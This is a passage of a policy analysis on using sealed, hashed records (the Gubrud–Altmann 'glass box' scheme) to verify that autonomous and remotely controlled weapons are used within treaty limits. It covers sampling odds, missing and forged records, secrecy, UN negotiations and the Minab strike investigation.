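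Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons, because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. Storage is cheap. Five minutes of video at 5 megabits per second takes up about 190 megabytes, so a two-terabyte disk could hold recordings of 10,000 attacks. But the extra cost is more likely to be negligible for a large reusable drone than for a small one that an army buys by the thousand, where a tamper-resistant recorder might be a noticeable part of the price.

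The scheme remains a concept. In 2024 Altmann called for computer scientists to develop and test it in simulations, and for states to test the hardware later. One suggested model was the UK-Norway Initiative, in which the two countries worked on ways to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads without revealing their design.

### Extending the scheme to permitted weapons

Gubrud and Altmann would permit few autonomous weapons, mainly supervised systems that shoot down incoming projectiles. These systems would have to give their operators adequate information and as much time as possible to abort, and could never attack people on their own. A treaty could also list simple "automatic" devices, such as mines, proximity fuzes and heat-seeking missiles, as exempt from the ban. Gubrud's 2014 note would also allow systems that make no significant lethal decisions and some that states exempt for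 "pragmatic reasons".

The 2013 paper proposes applying the recording scheme to the permitted defensive systems too, though Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still had to study how to include them. None of the exceptions clearly covers a munition that searches for radars. The scheme's designers would therefore probably ban such a munition, and applying the scheme to it goes beyond what they proposed.

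In the original scheme, an investigator looks for a person's command before each shot. An autonomous weapon fires without one, so the investigator would instead compare what the weapon did with the settings that a named person had sealed before activating it. The record would need at least these entries:

| Entry | Where and when to record it | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who activated the weapon and who authorised it | Console, before launch | Who is answerable for the attack |
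| Mission parameters | Console, before launch | Which targets, area, duration and number of attacks that person allowed |
| Software version | Console and weapon, before launch | Whether testers and lawyers had reviewed it |
| Latest information about the area, with its date | Console, before launch | What the commander knew about civilians |
| Position and time | Weapon, throughout the mission | Whether the weapon stayed within its limits |
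| Each engagement, with the sensor readings that triggered it | Weapon, at the strike | Whether the object fitted the target profile |
| Link status | Both, throughout the mission | Whether anyone could have intervened |
| Abort commands | Console when sent, weapon when received | Whether anyone tried to stop the attack, and what happened |

Suppose a commander allows a munition to operate for thirty minutes over 25 square kilometres and seals these settings at 14:00. According to the record, the link failed at 14:15, the operator sent an abort command at 14:20 that never arrived, and the munition struck a radar at 14:22, 400 metres inside its boundary. Investigators could learn from the record, but not from the wreckage, that the munition stayed within its limits and that the operator had tried to stop it. They would then know to ask what the operator had seen and whether the commander should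 have expected jamming and chosen another weapon.

A ship's gun would need a somewhat different record. The gun may fire at several missiles within seconds, and its settings may stay the same for days, so the important entries would be when the crew switched it to automatic mode, who authorized the switch, and when the crew switched it back.

The position in the record is only the weapon's estimate. If an enemy sends the weapon false satellite signals, it may record a strike as inside the boundary when the strike was two kilometres outside. Investigators would need to compare the record with the site of the strike.

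In the networks of sensors and launchers that Sari discusses in EJIL: Talk!, a recorder on the missile might log only an instruction to fire. If a computer in another vehicle chose the target, that computer would need a recorder too, and each recorder would have to log which machine sent the instruction.

### How many attacks to check

The treaty organisation could choose records at random or request those of a particular attack it had doubts about. Altmann suggests that it might challenge an attack in which the weapon reacted too fast for a person to have been in control. A fast reaction would not indicate a violation if the weapon was a permitted autonomous one, so credible reports of civilian deaths would be a better reason to challenge its use.

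If a share p of the recorded attacks break the rules, the chance that n random checks include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of recorded attacks that break the rules | 100 checks | 150 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 63% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 14% | 26% |

A small organisation could check a large army, because the chance that a random sample of attacks includes a violation depends little on the total number of attacks. If 2% of attacks break the rules, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including a violation whether the state carried out 10,000 attacks or a million, and about a 90% chance if it carried out only 500.

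The organisation should pick individual attacks rather than whole missions. Suppose each mission includes ten attacks and all the violations happen in 2% of the missions. If the organisation examined ten whole missions, it would still check 100 attacks, but its chance of finding a violation would fall to 18%.

These figures assume that examiners recognise every violation they see. If they missed half, they would need about 300 checks instead of 150 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If 100 checks find no violations, the organisation can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of recorded attacks broke the rules. For an army with 10,000 recorded attacks, that could still mean nearly 300 violations.

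Random checks work well for exposing a common practice, such as letting munitions search for longer than the rules allow, but much less well for exposing a single terrible mistake. If 100 records are selected from 10,000 attacks, any particular attack has only a 1% chance of being checked. To investigate a strike on a hospital, the organisation would need the right to demand that particular record.

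### Attacks that leave no record

If a state broke the rules in 2% of its attacks and recorded none of those attacks, random checks of its records would never find them, however many were made. Gubrud and Altmann propose registering every weapon and having inspectors regularly examine its glass box, which could detect a missile launch or gunshot independently. This would make it harder to leave out an attack by a registered drone that returns to base, but it would not help with unregistered drones.

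Stock records could expose some gaps in the attack records. If a state has registered 1,000 munitions, holds 700 in store and has records of 250 attacks, it has to account for the other 50. Witnesses can help too. If people film a strike and the state has lodged no hash for that time, either the strike was not the state's or the state failed to record it. Time alone would be a weak guide in a large war, because with 1,000 strikes a day, about seven would fall within five minutes of the time a witness gave. Gubrud's 2014 note suggests that the sealed record could also tie an attack to a place, which would make matching easier.

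Single-use munitions are harder to check because the attack destroys the recorder along with the weapon. Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station calculate and store both hashes. Altmann acknowledges that the detailed rules still need to be worked out.

A weak link might carry a small part of this data. At 10 kilobits per second, sending a 20-kilobyte still image takes 16 seconds, which would fit into a 30-second dive. Sending the hash takes a fraction of a second, but nobody can check a hash against data that no longer exist.

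If the enemy jams the link, the munition cannot send its data, and the only surviving record is the one the console sealed before launch. That record would still show who launched the munition, with which software and within what limits, but not where it went or what it hit. Designers could have the munition drop a small recorder before its dive, but someone would have to find it, possibly behind enemy lines. A simpler rule would give munitions less time and a smaller area to operate in when their final data are unlikely to survive, so that the launch record leaves less unexplained.

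States will also lose weapons to gunfire, crashes and failed batteries, and could report an embarrassing attack as a loss. In the example with 1,000 registered munitions, suppose the state launched 300 and reported the 50 without an attack record as lost. Even if the other 250 records show no violations, up to one launch in six could have ended in one. The organisation could compare loss rates between areas. If munitions disappeared in 5% of missions over open country but 30% over towns, it would have reason to investigate, although heavier jamming around towns might explain the difference.

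### Records that were false from the start

A matching hash shows that nobody changed the data after the recorder sealed them, but not that the data were true. A state could play prepared video into the console while an officer with a valid key pressed the button at the right moment, and the hash would still match.

Gubrud and Altmann argue that states could make the records of an attack difficult to forge. The console and the weapon would record the attack separately, so a forger would have to fake two records that agree. Inspectors would check that the boxes work and that technicians have installed them properly. However, Altmann lists cheating and countermeasures among the subjects that still need systematic study. Engineers could add cameras that digitally sign each image, but someone could point such a camera at a screen and get a signed picture of a fake scene.

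The strongest protection is that the state has to commit to a record before it knows what evidence outsiders will find. Suppose a munition hits a bus and the state immediately seals a false record of a strike on a radar three kilometres away. The burnt-out bus, a mobile phone video or a satellite photograph could later contradict that record. Without the seal, the state could wait for the evidence and then write an account that fitted it.

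This protection depends on how soon the hash leaves the state's control. In the 2013 version, inspectors would collect hashes on periodic visits, so a state that had found a way into its glass boxes might have weeks to replace a record. Altmann later suggested collecting the hashes remotely from a national server, which could reduce that time to a day or less.

The hash function also has to be secure. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, a once widely used hash function. A state able to do this with attack records could prepare a true version and a false but favourable one with the same hash, then decide later which to hand over. The treaty organisation would need the right to require a newer function well before the old one failed.

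### Keeping military secrets

Under Gubrud and Altmann's proposal, the state would keep the recordings and release them only for an inquiry into a suspicious attack or for a limited number of random checks. By then the information should no longer affect the fighting, since Altmann expects a delay of some months, probably not much more than a year. This is a fairly good answer to the objection that armed forces will never share such data.

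A year of secrecy may be enough to protect an operation but not a weapon, because armies keep munitions in service much longer and the images that triggered an attack could help an enemy design better decoys. The state could reduce this risk by sealing each entry separately. It could then open the entries for position, duration and link status, and open the sensor images only if the investigation concerned target recognition.

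An enemy who stole the database of hashes could use the times it contains to count the attacks from each console and see when its crew was most active. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore too optimistic when they also say that a stolen database would contain only "strings of gibberish". A state could instead combine each day's hashes into a single code and submit it at a fixed hour. Months later it would release the full list of hashes, which the organisation could check against the daily code before choosing its sample.

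An autonomous weapon's launch record might contain so few settings that an enemy could guess them from the record's hash, which would be impossible with a whole video recording. The enemy could calculate the hash of every plausible combination of settings until one matched. The state could prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before calculating the hash, and keeping the number secret until it opened the record.

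A state might still refuse to open a record. The organisation could not recover the record's contents from the hash, but the treaty could make the refusal itself a breach, which the organisation could at least prove.

### Presence is not judgement

Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Keys can be passed to someone else, and video that shows only a person's hands may not identify them. It is even harder to prove that the person used judgement, because an operator who approves whatever the software suggests, as crews under pressure have done, leaves much the same record as one who has thought carefully about each target.

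Their standard for remotely controlled weapons requires the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's own assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. The operator's approval must be an unmistakable action, and the system may ask for confirmation. A recording could show whether the operator took that action and what was on the screen. The screen's contents are often enough to show that a proper judgement was impossible. For example, nobody could use a screen that showed only a symbol on a map to tell a troop carrier from a bus.

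Where the screen did show enough, investigators could give the same information to other trained officers and ask what they would have done. They would have to mix the case with others so that the officers did not know which attack had gone wrong. If 18 out of 20 said they would not have attacked, that would be good evidence that the original decision was careless, but not proof of what the operator was thinking.

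For an autonomous weapon, the equivalent test would use what the commander knew before activating it. The date of the commander's information about the area would matter most, since a commander who relied on a six-month-old photograph could not have known who was there on the morning of the attack. But armies may also have information that never reaches the commander, so investigators would need the planners' files as well as the launch record.

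### When a state investigates itself

For now, such investigations depend on the state that carried out the attack. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 required internal investigations but did not require anyone to keep the records needed for them. An army may not know that an incident occurred if its munition destroyed itself while out of contact. The duty to investigate would therefore have to cover incidents credibly reported by outsiders as well as those the army itself suspects.

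Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed operational logs that would help to fill this gap. According to the United Nations transcript, they asked for records sufficient to "recount and review" how the weapons had functioned. The request was modest, since it used "should" and gave outsiders no access. The summary of the adopted report by in den Bosch, recorded in another United Nations transcript, mentions no such duty.

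Delegations also disagreed about the word "internal". Peru could accept dropping it and referring only to effective mechanisms, which would allow an outside body. Ukraine argued that the duties to suppress and investigate violations reflect customary law and do not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. Mozambique wanted to keep the mechanisms internal and let each state decide how to set them up.

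The public may learn little from an internal investigation, as a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows. The strike killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). By 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation.

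The Minab strike was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. The American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that helps people find and choose targets, to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

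A sealed record of the approval would answer few of the questions about Minab. It would probably show that a person had authorised the strike, which nobody seriously disputes. More useful evidence would be the date of the intelligence, the warnings and who received them, what the software recommended, and how long anyone spent on the target. The scheme might not have produced answers any sooner, because under Altmann's timetable the treaty organisation could still have been waiting for the records in November. But it would have sealed the records in the first days of the war, so investigators could later have checked that nobody had removed a warning from the file.

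Sealing could also make internal investigations more reliable, even without a treaty. If every unit sent its hashes to headquarters each day, a commander who feared punishment could not edit the log without detection before investigators arrived. Headquarters could still protect the army as a whole, but it would be working from the original records.

### Who would hold the codes

States are not close to creating a treaty organisation to hold the hashes. The November conference produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

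Altmann suggests that states could begin without a treaty, to build confidence. A trusted intermediary would hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording was authentic. Finding an intermediary that both the United States and Russia trusted might take years, but a state could also publish one combined hash each day on a public website, where anyone could copy it. The state would not have to release any record, but if it released one to answer an accusation, others could confirm that it had sealed the record by the day after the strike.
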